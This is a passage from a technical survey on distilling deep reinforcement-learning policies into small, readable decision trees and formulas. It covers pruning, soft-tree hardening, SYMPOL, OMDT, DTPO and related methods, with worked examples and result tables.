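A rarely visited node may still matter a lot, so DACP reruns the policy after each cut and measures its return. It keeps the cut only if the return has not dropped too far since the previous step and remains above an overall minimum. If cutting a batch of nodes fails this test, DACP halves the batch and tries again, until it has isolated the nodes that must stay.

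All three strategies also merge neighbouring leaves that hold the same action, which doesn't change the policy's behaviour. CART often produces such leaves because it chooses its tests by Gini impurity.

DACP gave the best results in most environments. On CartPole, its last step reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without reducing performance. Results were more erratic in the continuous version of LunarLander, where the teacher scored 262.

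| Leaves | Average return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 |
| 120 | 154.6 |
| 32 | 206.4 |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 120, and kept 87 per cent of the unpruned tree's return with 1/32 of its leaves. But returns varied between episodes by roughly 100 points around these averages. Even an average over 100 episodes is therefore uncertain by about 10 points, so DACP can easily accept a bad cut or reject a good one.

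DACP also never checks whether the pruned tree still agrees with the teacher. This is reasonable if the tree will replace the network but risky if it is meant to explain the network, because a rarely reached branch that adds nothing to the return may be the only part of the tree that shows some strange behavior of the network.

Pruning can make a tree more faithful to the network it imitates. In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard (2024) studied trees that predict a deep network's Q-values using linear formulas at the leaves. Restricting the trees while they grew had little or no consistent effect on performance, but pruning them afterwards brought their predictions closer to the network's.

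### Fewer regions with a formula in each

Another way to keep a policy small is to divide the state space into a few large regions and put a linear formula in each. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) does this without a tree. Each region has a reference point, and each state belongs to the region with the nearest reference point, an arrangement called a Voronoi partition. The boundary between two neighbouring regions is a slanted line or plane halfway between their points. For instance, reference points at (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the boundary x + y = 1.

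The method starts with one region and fits a linear formula to the teacher's recorded actions there. It then looks for states that are far from the reference point and where the formula's action has a low Q-value, as estimated by the teacher's critic network. It clusters these states, adds the cluster centres as new reference points, and refits all the formulas. However, a low Q-value does not always mean that the formula is bad, because in some states every action has a low value. The method creates new regions around these states too. VIPER's weight avoids this problem by using the difference between Q-values in the same state.

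| Task | Teacher's return | Surrogate's return | Regions | Regions with random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Mountain car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| Bipedal walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

The figures are averages over 20 runs. The last column gives the number of regions when the method chose new reference points at random. Random placement scored slightly higher on the mountain car and the lunar lander, so the critic helped mainly by keeping the number of regions down.

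One mountain-car controller has only three regions, and its formulas are easy to follow. The car starts in a valley and has to swing back and forth to escape on the right. In the middle region, the force is −1.846 × position + 39.945 × velocity − 1.567. At a position of −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, the force on a car at rest is −0.64, which pushes it left. Once the car is moving right faster than about 0.016, the force becomes positive and speeds it up. On the right-hand slope, the controller pushes right at full force. The walker's controller is harder to follow, with about 117 regions and 24 variables. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries may be too complex to give any insight, since each one depends on the distances to all the neighbouring reference points.

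ORCAID, from Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, combines linear formulas with an oblique tree. It works as follows.

1. Run the teacher, group the visited states into clusters, and sample new states around the cluster centres. This stops the most frequently visited states from dominating the data. Label the samples with the teacher's actions.
2. At each node, try many random slanted boundaries. For each, fit a linear formula on either side and measure the squared error. If the best boundary is not good enough, refine it with an evolutionary search.
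3. Remove features from the leaf formulas if dropping them hardly increases the error.
4. Merge adjacent leaves if one formula can serve both, and simplify the logical conditions that define the merged regions.
5. Repeat the training with DAgger, adding only states where surrogate and teacher differ substantially.

One ORCAID model for swinging a pendulum upright has three tests and four formulas. The first test is 0.24y + 0.97 × angular velocity ≥ 0.60, which depends mostly on how fast the pendulum is turning. Models of this depth reached about 88 per cent of the teacher's return. An axis-aligned tree with a similar return took more than 200 lines to print.

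The next table gives each surrogate's size and, in brackets, its return as a percentage of the teacher's, averaged over nine runs. Cubist is an older method that learns rules with linear formulas but tests only one feature at a time.

| Task | ORCAID | Axis-aligned tree | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 24 (98%) | 185 (99%) | 49 (97%) |
| Pendulum | 59 (92%) | 1,625 (93%) | 250 (95%) |
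| Swimmer | 62 (90%) | 2,384 (95%) | 2,761 (101%) |
| Double pendulum | 146 (103%) | 4,147 (5%) | 1,595 (69%) |
| Lunar lander | 316 (90%) | 4,099 (39%) | 1,161 (88%) |
| Hopper | 720 (89%) | 4,238 (17%) | 850 (86%) |
| Half-cheetah | 3,215 (78%) | 6,032 (47%) | 7,500 (85%) |

Part of ORCAID's size advantage over trees comes from how Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure size. For an axis-aligned tree, they add the number of features to the depth of each leaf and sum the results over all leaves. A full tree of depth three with two features therefore has a size of 40. Counting a feature and a threshold for each of its seven tests and an action for each of its eight leaves gives only 22. For a full tree of depth ten with three features, their measure gives more than four times the second count. That is still far too little to explain the 27-fold difference for the pendulum.

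The half-cheetah remains difficult to control with a tree small enough to read. ORCAID's surrogate loses over a fifth of the return and still has 3,215 parameters, not many fewer than the 4,610 in the CartPole network used earlier as an example of an unreadable policy. The best axis-aligned tree in the pruning experiments had 1,024 leaves and scored 5,023, compared with its teacher's 8,898. INTERPRETER succeeded on the same robot with at most 64 nodes, which is hard to reconcile with these results, although the teachers and the permitted tests differed across the studies.

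### What simplicity costs across tasks

Methods are hard to compare because each study uses its own tasks, teachers and measure of size. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), applies one procedure to about 40,000 distilled policies, including linear formulas, axis-aligned trees, oblique trees and small neural networks. The tasks come from classic control, the robot simulator MuJoCo, and Atari games with object positions as inputs.

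The study estimates how readable a single decision is by inference time, the time the policy takes to choose an action, and how readable the whole policy is by program size. Both measures depend on how the programmer writes the policy. In the INTERPRETER experiments, the same trees took an average of 236 microseconds per action in a standard machine-learning library and less than half that as plain Python. Program size can also mislead, because one line of code can multiply two large matrices. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues therefore "unfold" every policy before measuring it, writing out each operation separately. The unfolded CartPole network contains 4,480 multiplications, while a tree of depth two contains at most three comparisons.

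The surrogates matched their teachers on classic control tasks but, on average, not in MuJoCo and Atari. No type of policy offered the best balance of readability and return on every task, so choosing between a tree, an oblique tree and a formula requires trying them. Simpler policies sometimes achieved higher returns than more complex ones, as the pruned and distilled trees occasionally did in the other studies.

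### When a small network is easier to read than a tree

Lipton warns that a very deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network, and he extends the warning to long lists of rules and to linear models with very many inputs. He is clearly right about reading a whole policy. VIPER's best Pong tree had 769 nodes, too many to hold in mind at once, while a network with four inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has only 16 weights and offsets.

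For a single decision, the tree is usually easier to follow. The 50-leaf staircase for x + y ≤ 1 can be arranged so that no state needs more than six tests. For this reason, *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) measures a tree's complexity by the average number of tests per decision. It argues that counting all the nodes could penalise an accurate tree that handles most cases quickly and needs complex logic only for a few outliers. The average suits a person checking one action after an accident, but someone who wants to edit the policy or predict its behaviour also has to read the branches that handle the outliers.

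Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out a model's answer by hand and then predict its answer after a small change to the input. Participants were less accurate and took longer as the number of operations increased. They did better with trees and with logistic regression, a simple linear model, than with neural networks, even though each network had a single hidden layer of three units. In one example tree, a path with five tests took 17 operations and a path with ten took 32. The experiment supports using inference time as a stand-in for readability, but it gives little evidence about how well people understand a whole policy, because the tasks concerned single answers from small models of artificial data with two to five features.

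Evidence on whole policies is thinner. In a survey of 19 machine-learning practitioners, INTERPRETER's Pong program received the highest ratings of four kinds of policy for interpretability and trust. But participants were told that they did not have to read the policies carefully, and the survey did not test whether they had understood them. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked six language models to judge ORCAID against the axis-aligned tree on nine tasks. All six chose ORCAID on seven tasks, and they split evenly on the hopper and the half-cheetah. They mostly justified their choices by the small number of regions and parameters, which the size count had already measured.

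## Training soft trees by gradient descent and making them hard

Unlike CART, the gradient descent used to train neural networks adjusts all of a model's parameters together, in small steps that reduce the error. It cannot train an ordinary tree, because a slight change to a threshold either changes no decisions or flips some of them outright, so the error has no useful gradient. A soft decision tree avoids this problem by sending each input down both branches, with probabilities that change smoothly. The difficult part is then converting the soft tree into one with yes-or-no tests.

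### How a soft tree chooses an action

The usual design comes from Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. Each internal node has a weight for every feature and an offset b, and it sends the input x to the right with probability

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here w·x is the weighted sum of the features. The sigmoid function σ turns any number z into a probability, which is 0.5 when z is 0, about 0.73 when z is 1, and about 0.95 when z is 3. The input goes left with probability 1 − p. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every action. The tree's output is the average of all the leaves' action probabilities, with each leaf weighted by the product of the branch probabilities along its path.

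Take an invented tree of depth two that balances a pole on a cart. Let a be the pole's lean and v its angular velocity, both in convenient units and positive to the right. The three nodes compute:

- root: z = 4a + 5v
- left node: z = 2a − 2
- right node: z = 2a

Suppose the pole leans right by 0.5 and is swinging slowly to the left, with v = −0.2. At the root, z is 2 − 1 = 1, so the input goes right with probability 0.731. The left node sends it right with probability 0.269, and the right node sends it right with probability 0.731.

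| Path to the leaf | Share | Leaf's probability of pushing right | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.269 × 0.731 = 0.197 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| left, right | 0.269 × 0.269 = 0.072 | 0.9 | 0.065 |
| right, left | 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197 | 0.8 | 0.157 |
| right, right | 0.731 × 0.731 = 0.534 | 0.9 | 0.481 |

The products add up to 0.72, so the tree pushes right.

Gradient descent trains a soft tree to imitate a teacher by bringing the leaves' probabilities closer to the teacher's, weighting each leaf by the probability that the input reaches it. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than its chosen action alone. In Frosst and Hinton's experiment with handwritten digits, a soft tree of depth eight classified at most 94.45 per cent of test images correctly when trained on the true labels, and 96.76 per cent when trained on a blend of the labels and a network's predictions. The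 network reached 99.21 per cent.

Training can stall if a node sends nearly all inputs to one side, where the sigmoid is almost flat. Frosst and Hinton therefore penalise uneven splits, and halve the penalty at each level down because uneven splits are often appropriate at lower nodes. The penalty suits digit classification, where the classes are roughly equal in size. A policy may need a node near the root that separates a rare emergency from everything else, and the penalty would discourage that split.

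### Soft trees with and without a teacher

In *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies in Soft Decision Trees*, Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a neural policy for the Mario AI benchmark, a platform game. Each node has one weight per input, so they could draw a node's weights as a heatmap and see which parts of the game state pushed the decision one way or the other. They also traced which inputs led to which mixtures of actions. Deeper trees performed closer to the teacher but, as Saulières notes, were harder to interpret. Coppens and colleagues call the work "preliminary steps" towards interpreting the policy.

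A soft tree can need more parameters than an ordinary tree to perform equally well. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) distilled both kinds of tree from the same deep Q-networks by behaviour cloning. On CartPole, the smallest soft tree that averaged the full 200 points had 52 parameters, while the smallest such ordinary tree had three tests, or six parameters (ten counting the action in each leaf). On the mountain car, the best soft tree had depth five and 190 parameters, against 1,419 for the network, and its return came close to the network's. Deeper soft trees agreed with the teacher less often, apparently because they overfitted, and beyond depth seven they had more parameters than the network. Ordinary trees agreed with the teacher more often as they grew, up to depth nine. In a racing game played from raw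 pixels, no soft tree completed the task, while ordinary trees of depth 16 matched the teacher on single tracks. Matching it was made somewhat easier by repeated frames, since every episode on a track started from the same point.

Because gradient descent can train a soft tree, the tree can also replace the network during reinforcement learning, without a teacher. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) first compared Q-learning with a policy-gradient method for training such a tree. They analysed a chain of four states in which the agent should move towards the middle, so the best threshold for a one-test tree is 2.5. They set the leaves to sensible values and looked for thresholds where the average update is zero, since learning could stop there. Q-learning had five such thresholds, only one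 of them at 2.5, while the policy-gradient method had one, at about 2.47. The example is tiny, but it gave them a reason to train their trees with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

The four test tasks were cart pole, lunar lander, a simulation in which two drones follow spreading wildfires, and a small StarCraft II battle in which three units hunt for enemies. In the battle, the policy received 37 numbers instead of the screen image and chose from ten commands instead of using a mouse and keyboard. The best soft trees equalled or beat the best neural networks on all four tasks, though the trees had not yet been made readable.

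### What hardening changes

Silva and colleagues harden a soft tree in three steps.

1. At each node, keep the feature with the largest weight and drop the others.
2. Divide the offset by that weight, which gives a threshold for the feature.
3. In each leaf, keep only the most probable action.

In the invented tree, the root becomes "is v above 0?" and the left node becomes "is a above 1?". The right node's test no longer matters because both leaves under it favour pushing right. The policy is now to push right if the pole is swinging right or leaning right by more than 1, and otherwise to push left.

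The hardened tree is much easier to read, but it is a different policy. With a = 0.5 and v = −0.2, the soft tree pushes right with probability 0.72, while the hardened tree pushes left because its root no longer uses the lean.

If the pole swings left faster, with v = −0.5, then z at the root is −0.5 and the input goes right with probability 0.378. The four leaves, in table order, have shares of 0.455, 0.167, 0.102 and 0.276. The most probable path leads to the leaf that pushes left. But the other three leaves all favour pushing right and together have the larger share, so the mixture pushes right with probability 0.53. Hardening would reverse the action here even if every node kept its full weighted sum, because a hard tree follows only one path.

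Choosing the feature with the largest weight is also somewhat arbitrary, because the weights depend on the features' units. If someone recorded the lean in units twice as large, its values would halve, and its weight at the root would double to 8 to compensate. The soft tree would act exactly as before, but hardening would now keep the lean and drop the velocity. Putting all features on a common scale reduces this problem, although a dropped feature with a slightly smaller weight can still matter almost as much as the one kept.

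The measured cost varies widely. These are the average returns that Silva and colleagues report for their best agents:

| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Neural network | Tree cloned from the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 66.3 |
| Lunar lander | 97.9 | −88 | 87.7 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II battle | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 | −3.0 |

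Hardening barely lowered the return on cart pole but ruined performance on lunar lander. The hardened trees beat the cloned trees on every task, by a factor of seven on cart pole, but the cloned tree's 66 points there is a very weak result for a distilled tree. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, distilled trees of depth five with a version of DAgger and scored 446 on cart pole. They also repeated the hardening experiment, and the soft tree's cart-pole return fell from 500 to 128. Neither study explains why one cart-pole tree survived hardening and the other did not. The difference may depend on whether one weight happened to dominate at each node, which training for return does not encourage.

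Hardening reduces a surrogate's action agreement with its teacher in the same way. Agreement measured on the soft tree does not reliably predict the hardened tree's agreement, so anyone who hardens a surrogate has to measure it again.

### Sharper tests and a second round of imitation

One remedy is to make the soft tests nearly hard before converting them. Frosst and Hinton multiply each node's sum by a number β:

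p = σ(β(w·x + b))

The larger β is, the more abruptly the probability jumps from 0 to 1. (Some papers use the temperature, T = 1/β, instead.) In the fast-swing state above, the mixture pushes right with probability 0.53 when β is 1, 0.38 when β is 2, and 0.11 when β is 10. The last value is close to 0.1, the probability at the leaf on the most probable path.

A steep sigmoid is hard to train, however, because it is flat nearly everywhere. In the slow-swing state, raising β from 1 to 10 cuts the slope at the root from about 0.2 to 0.0005, so gradient descent would barely move the root's weights. The usual compromise is annealing, which starts with gentle slopes and steepens them during training. Silva and colleagues instead learn the steepness as another parameter.

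Sharpening removes the disagreement between the mixture and its most probable path. It does not change the weighted sums, so it naturally produces an oblique tree, as in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), which "freezes" soft trees at temperatures such as 0.01. Reducing each sum to one feature still changes the policy. In the slow-swing state, 4a + 5v is positive but v is negative, so testing v alone gives the opposite result however steep the split is.

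Another option is to treat the soft tree as a teacher. In *SkillTree*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a soft tree to control a robot arm by choosing from a fixed list of skills, each a learned sequence of movements. Because keeping only the largest weight often damages performance, they ran the soft tree, recorded its choices and fitted an ordinary tree to them. This second tree was simpler and performed better. Fitting a new tree lets the tests and thresholds adapt to using single features, which is not possible when weights are dropped from a finished tree. However, if the soft tree was itself a surrogate, this adds a second round of imitation error. Only the choice of skill is readable in *SkillTree*, since a neural network still turns each skill into movements.

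### SYMPOL: a hard tree throughout training

Marton and colleagues avoid the conversion with SYMPOL, which trains an axis-aligned tree by gradient descent while keeping it hard. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every feature. When the agent acts, the node uses only the feature with the highest score and rounds the sigmoid's output to 0 or 1, so the input follows one path. Neither operation has a useful slope, so SYMPOL computes the gradient for the update as though the selection and rounding had not happened. This is called the straight-through estimator. For example, if a node's sigmoid gives 0.45, the agent acts on 0, but the update adjusts the node as if its output could change smoothly from 0.45.

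Such a gradient is only approximate, and hard trees would be unstable to train even with an exact one, because changing the test at the root reroutes whole groups of states. To reduce this instability, Marton and colleagues collect more experience between updates as training goes on, eventually 128 times as much as at the start, and enlarge the batches at the same rate. Their policy is a tree, but the critic, which estimates values during training, is a neural network, since nobody needs to read it once training ends.

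They measured the loss from conversion with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread. Values above 0.8 count as large. Between the trained model and the model that finally acts, d was 3.13 for hardened soft trees, between 2.5 and 3.4 for trees distilled from a network, and −0.02 for SYMPOL. SYMPOL's figure is close to zero by construction, because it converts nothing. The returns are the better test of whether the method works:

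| Task | Soft tree | Hardened soft tree | SYMPOL | Distilled tree, depth 8 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 128 | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −205 | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar lander | −124 | −221 | −57 | −150 | 241 |
| Mountain car | −4 | −10 | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −323 | −854 | −191 |

Each score is an average over 25 episodes, five from each of five training runs. SYMPOL clearly outperformed the distilled tree on the lunar lander and the pendulum, but had little or no advantage elsewhere. On the lunar lander it still scored far below the network. It did better in grid worlds, where the inputs are categories and suit single-feature tests. In a grid world that requires crossing a gap in a strip of lava, it scored 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the distilled tree and 0.76 for the network.

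After pruning, SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average, compared with 292 for the distilled trees of depth eight and fewer than 17 for the hardened soft trees. As in the invented example, hardening can leave tests that no longer matter. The small trees that remain are easy to read but perform badly.

SYMPOL trains a tree policy without a teacher network, so the tree cannot be used to explain one.

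### Growing a soft tree one node at a time

A soft tree normally has a fixed depth and every branch is full, so each extra level doubles the number of leaves whether or not the policy needs them. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, grow the tree only where it differs from the teacher:

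1. Train the root on all the data, then split the data between its two branches.
2. Measure how far each leaf's action probabilities are from the teacher's.
3. Turn the worst leaf into a new node and train it only on the data that reaches it, leaving the nodes above unchanged.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the tree has as many nodes as allowed.

The teacher was a deep Q-network that controlled the heat pump in a simulated house. It observed the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature, and chose one of five power levels. Its reward fell as discomfort and electricity cost rose. Van Puyvelde and colleagues compared their uneven trees with full soft trees at 3, 7, 15 and 31 decision nodes, the sizes of full trees of depth two to five. They trained on two months of data and tested on 14 held-out days. Given enough nodes, the uneven trees came closer to the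 teacher's average daily reward than full trees of the same size. Training was also steadier, because nodes near the root could no longer shift and disrupt the ones below.

Each new node is trained only on the data that reaches it through one branch, so it cannot depend on contributions from the rest of the tree. Hardening should therefore change the tree's behavior less. But the method still hardens by keeping the largest weight at each node, and the study does not report how much reward is lost in that step. The method also freezes the upper nodes, so it no longer adjusts all the tests together, which was the reason for using gradient descent. This makes it similar to CART, whose trees need no hardening. The study does not compare the method with CART, so it does not show whether the soft version is worth the extra work.

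### Reading the soft tree itself

Leaving the tree soft avoids the damage done by hardening, but makes decisions hard to explain because every leaf contributes to every action. In a soft tree of depth eight, a full explanation of one decision involves all 255 internal nodes, each with a weight for every feature. Frosst and Hinton acknowledge that averaging the leaves makes explanations exponentially more complex. They therefore take the output from the most probable leaf alone, which reduces the number of nodes to eight and made their classifier only marginally less accurate. That small loss is acceptable for a single prediction, but an agent takes many actions in a row, and the fast-swing example shows that the two ways of using the same tree can give different actions near a boundary. It is therefore sensible to let the agent act from the most probable leaf as well, and to measure its return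 that way, so that an explanation that follows one path describes what the agent actually does.

Even along one path, each test is a weighted sum of the inputs, which is easier to interpret when the inputs form a picture than when they are a list of joint angles and velocities. In a tree that Frosst and Hinton trained to predict the winner of Connect 4, it is easy to see that the root's weights separated games played around the edges of the board from games played in the centre.

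Reusing the sums also makes them easier to follow. *CDT* (2020) splits the policy into two soft trees. One combines the raw inputs into a few new features, and the other chooses actions by testing those features. A reader then learns a handful of combinations instead of a new one at every node. On CartPole and the lunar lander, these cascading trees learned faster than single soft trees and reached higher returns, and their results depended less on depth.

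The evidence on how well people can read these trees covers only the hardened form. Silva and colleagues gave 15 people a hardened cart-pole tree, a hardened list of rules and a network with drastically simplified weights, and asked them to work out the action in five states. Participants were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as more usable and interpretable. When they saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have given up on it.

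## Deciding whether to distil a network or train the tree directly

A tree meant to replace a network can be trained on reward alone, as SYMPOL does, instead of being distilled from a network. The main argument for direct training is that, among trees of the same size, the one that best imitates a network may not earn the highest return. This argument does not apply to trees meant to explain a network.

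### How an optimal teacher can produce a poor tree

In the four-cell world, all actions in the goal cell are equally good, so a teacher can go left there and still be optimal. Suppose it goes right in both left-hand cells, down in the top right cell and left in the goal. A one-test tree has only two leaves, so it cannot reproduce all three of these actions.

If the tree tests x, one leaf covers both the top right cell and the goal, where the teacher's actions differ. An agent that reaches the goal stays there, so most of the recorded examples come from the goal, and the leaf gets "left". An agent that starts in the top row then alternates between right and left forever. This tree's average return is 49.75, but it would be 99.0 with "down" in that leaf. Both trees agree with the teacher in three of the four cells, so their action agreement is the same when each cell is counted once.

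Kohler and colleagues tested how often this happens. They ran Q-learning, which estimates Q-values by trial and error, 100 times and imitated the resulting policies with DAgger and VIPER. Q-learning consistently reached an optimal policy. When it broke ties between equally good actions by taking the first one listed, the teacher usually went left in the goal, and imitation often returned a poor tree. When it broke ties at random, VIPER almost always found an optimal one-test tree.

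All four actions in the goal cell are worth 100, so with exact Q-values VIPER gives the cell zero weight and should ignore it, however the teacher breaks ties. The goal cell still affected the tree, probably because Q-values learned in 10,000 steps are only estimates.

Changing how the teacher breaks ties cannot help if no optimal policy fits in a small tree. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a slippery maze with only one optimal policy. That policy takes 12.8 steps on average to reach the exit and needs a tree of depth four, while the best tree of depth two takes 13.3 steps. The smaller tree avoids a staircase-shaped part of the maze and acts suboptimally if it slips into that part. A person would probably prefer the smaller tree, but copying the optimal policy as closely as possible may not produce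 it.

### Finding the best tree when the model is known

Someone who knows the transition probabilities and rewards, and can list all the states, can search for the best tree directly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) introduces OMDT, which does this with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers.

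Its central quantity is f(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The program maximises

return = sum over all s and a of f(s, a) × R(s, a)

where R is the expected reward, under these constraints:

- The total of f(s, a) over all actions equals the probability of starting in s plus the discounted visits that arrive from other states or from s itself.
- Each internal node has one feature and one threshold, and each leaf has one action.
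- f(s, a) is zero unless state s reaches a leaf that holds action a.

For the optimal one-test tree in the four-cell world, the discounted visits are 0.25 for each left-hand cell, 0.4975 for the top right cell and 99.0025 for the goal. The top right figure is the sum of 0.25 from episodes that start there and 0.99 × 0.25 from episodes that arrive from the top left. Only the goal gives a reward, so the return is also 99.0025, the same average as before.

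As the solver runs, it finds better trees and lowers an upper bound on the return that any tree of that size could achieve. When its best tree's return equals the bound, the solver has proved that the tree is optimal. VIPER cannot prove this even when it finds the best tree.

Vos and Verwer compared the two methods on 13 small tasks, with trees of depth three. They gave VIPER an optimal teacher, so a poor teacher cannot explain its failures. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an unrestricted optimal policy scores 1.

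| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT after 5 minutes | OMDT after 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.43 |

After two hours, OMDT matched or beat VIPER on 11 of the 13 tasks and had proved its tree optimal on seven. On eight tasks, its trees with at most seven tests came close to the unrestricted optimum.

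Imitation can use up a small tree's leaves on states the tree never reaches. In the largest version of frozen lake, a slippery grid with holes, the teacher often crosses the right-hand side. VIPER used some of its tree's eight leaves to copy the teacher there, but the agent following the tree never reached that area. This left too few leaves for the left-hand side, where the agent fell into holes.

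The XOR result has a different cause. The correct action depends on two coordinates jointly, so testing either one alone is of little use, but CART chooses its tests one at a time. OMDT's perfect score shows that a tree of depth three can act optimally, so VIPER's low score comes from CART's greedy choice of tests. Imitation might still work with a better tree-fitting algorithm.

OMDT's main limit is scale. It solved the smallest Frozen Lake problem in two seconds, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the mixed-integer linear program it solves, and tic-tac-toe needs 218,175 constraints. Andriushchenko and colleagues' tool, dtPAYNT, starts with the set of all policies and is orders of magnitude faster.

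1. Find the best policy in the set, ignoring the limit on depth.
2. If this policy is no better than the best tree so far, discard the whole set.
3. Otherwise, check whether a tree of the allowed depth can represent it. If so, keep that tree as the new best.
4. If not, split the set into smaller ones and repeat the process for each.

dtPAYNT can also shorten an existing tree. In a problem with 1.5 million states, it cut a tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1 per cent of the performance. On some tasks it found optimal policies that fit in a tree of depth two, although the optimal policy computed by a standard tool did not fit even in depth five. This is the same problem as the teacher that goes left in the goal, on a larger scale.

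A deterministic simulator can replace a model. In *In Search of Trees*, Demirović, Schilling and Lukina enumerate trees and run each one, skipping those that would repeat an earlier run. Suppose a tree tests whether a feature is at least 1, and the smallest value that passes the test during the run is 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would change nothing, so the search skips to 3. On a cart-pole task with trees of depth two, skipping cut the average search time from 3.1 seconds to 0.2. With depth three and 20 thresholds per feature, searches on three control tasks averaged between 287 and 446 seconds. The resulting tree is optimal only for the starting states and thresholds included in the search, and the method does not handle random environments.

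### DTPO: refitting the tree after each batch of experience

Reinforcement learning can train a tree when the environment is random and its model unknown. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced decision tree policy optimization (DTPO), which uses policy gradients without a soft tree:

1. Start with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
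2. Run the tree for 10,000 steps and estimate the advantage of each action taken, with the help of a critic network.
3. For each visited state, calculate the action probabilities that a gradient step would produce. If pushing right did better than expected, for example, its probability might rise from 0.5 to 0.6.
4. Fit a new regression tree to these probabilities, and keep it if it improves the objective.
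5. Repeat from step 2. Every ten rounds, test a version that always takes the most probable action in each leaf, and return the best version at the end.

Each new tree can choose entirely different tests, so an early mistake at the root is not permanent. However, a new tree keeps information from earlier batches only if the latest batch reflects it, so the batches must be large. DTPO can also get stuck in a local optimum.

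Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, using trees of at most 16 leaves. VIPER's average return was higher on ten tasks and DTPO's on seven, although some differences were small and each average covers only three training runs. VIPER's teacher was a deep Q-network. These are some of the largest differences, with the returns of that teacher and of a network trained by PPO:

| Task | VIPER | DTPO | Deep Q-network | PPO network |
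|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| 3D navigation | 0 | 49.3 | 0 | 53.2 |
| Tiger and antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Pendulum | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |

VIPER did badly mostly where its teacher did badly. In the first three tasks, the PPO network performed well and could have been a teacher for DAgger, but the study did not try this. DTPO's wins there therefore support choosing a better teacher as much as they support training the tree directly. With up to 16 leaves in this study, VIPER's tree nearly matched its teacher on the frozen lake map where its eight-leaf tree had failed, which suggests that the disadvantage of imitation depends heavily on the size limit.

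### Making each test an action

In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) turn tree building into a reinforcement learning problem. The agent sees only lower and upper bounds on each feature of the state. Besides its ordinary actions, it can test whether a feature is at most some value. A test tightens the bounds and earns a fixed reward ζ, usually a small penalty. An ordinary action changes the state and resets the bounds.

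Here is one episode in the four-cell world, starting in the top left cell.

| Step | Cell | Bounds on x | Bounds on y | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | top left | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | ask "is x ≤ 1?" (yes) | ζ |
| 1 | top left | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | go right | 0 |
| 2 | top right | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | ask "is x ≤ 1?" (no) | ζ |
| 3 | top right | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | go down | 0 |
| 4 | goal | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | ask "is x ≤ 1?" (no) | ζ |
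| 5 | goal | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | go down | 1 |

Extraction starts with the policy's output at the widest bounds. If the output is a question, it becomes a test in the tree, and the process repeats with the new bounds on each side. If the output is an ordinary action, it becomes a leaf. The policy can be a neural network during training, but the extracted tree reproduces it exactly because the network's only input is the bounds.

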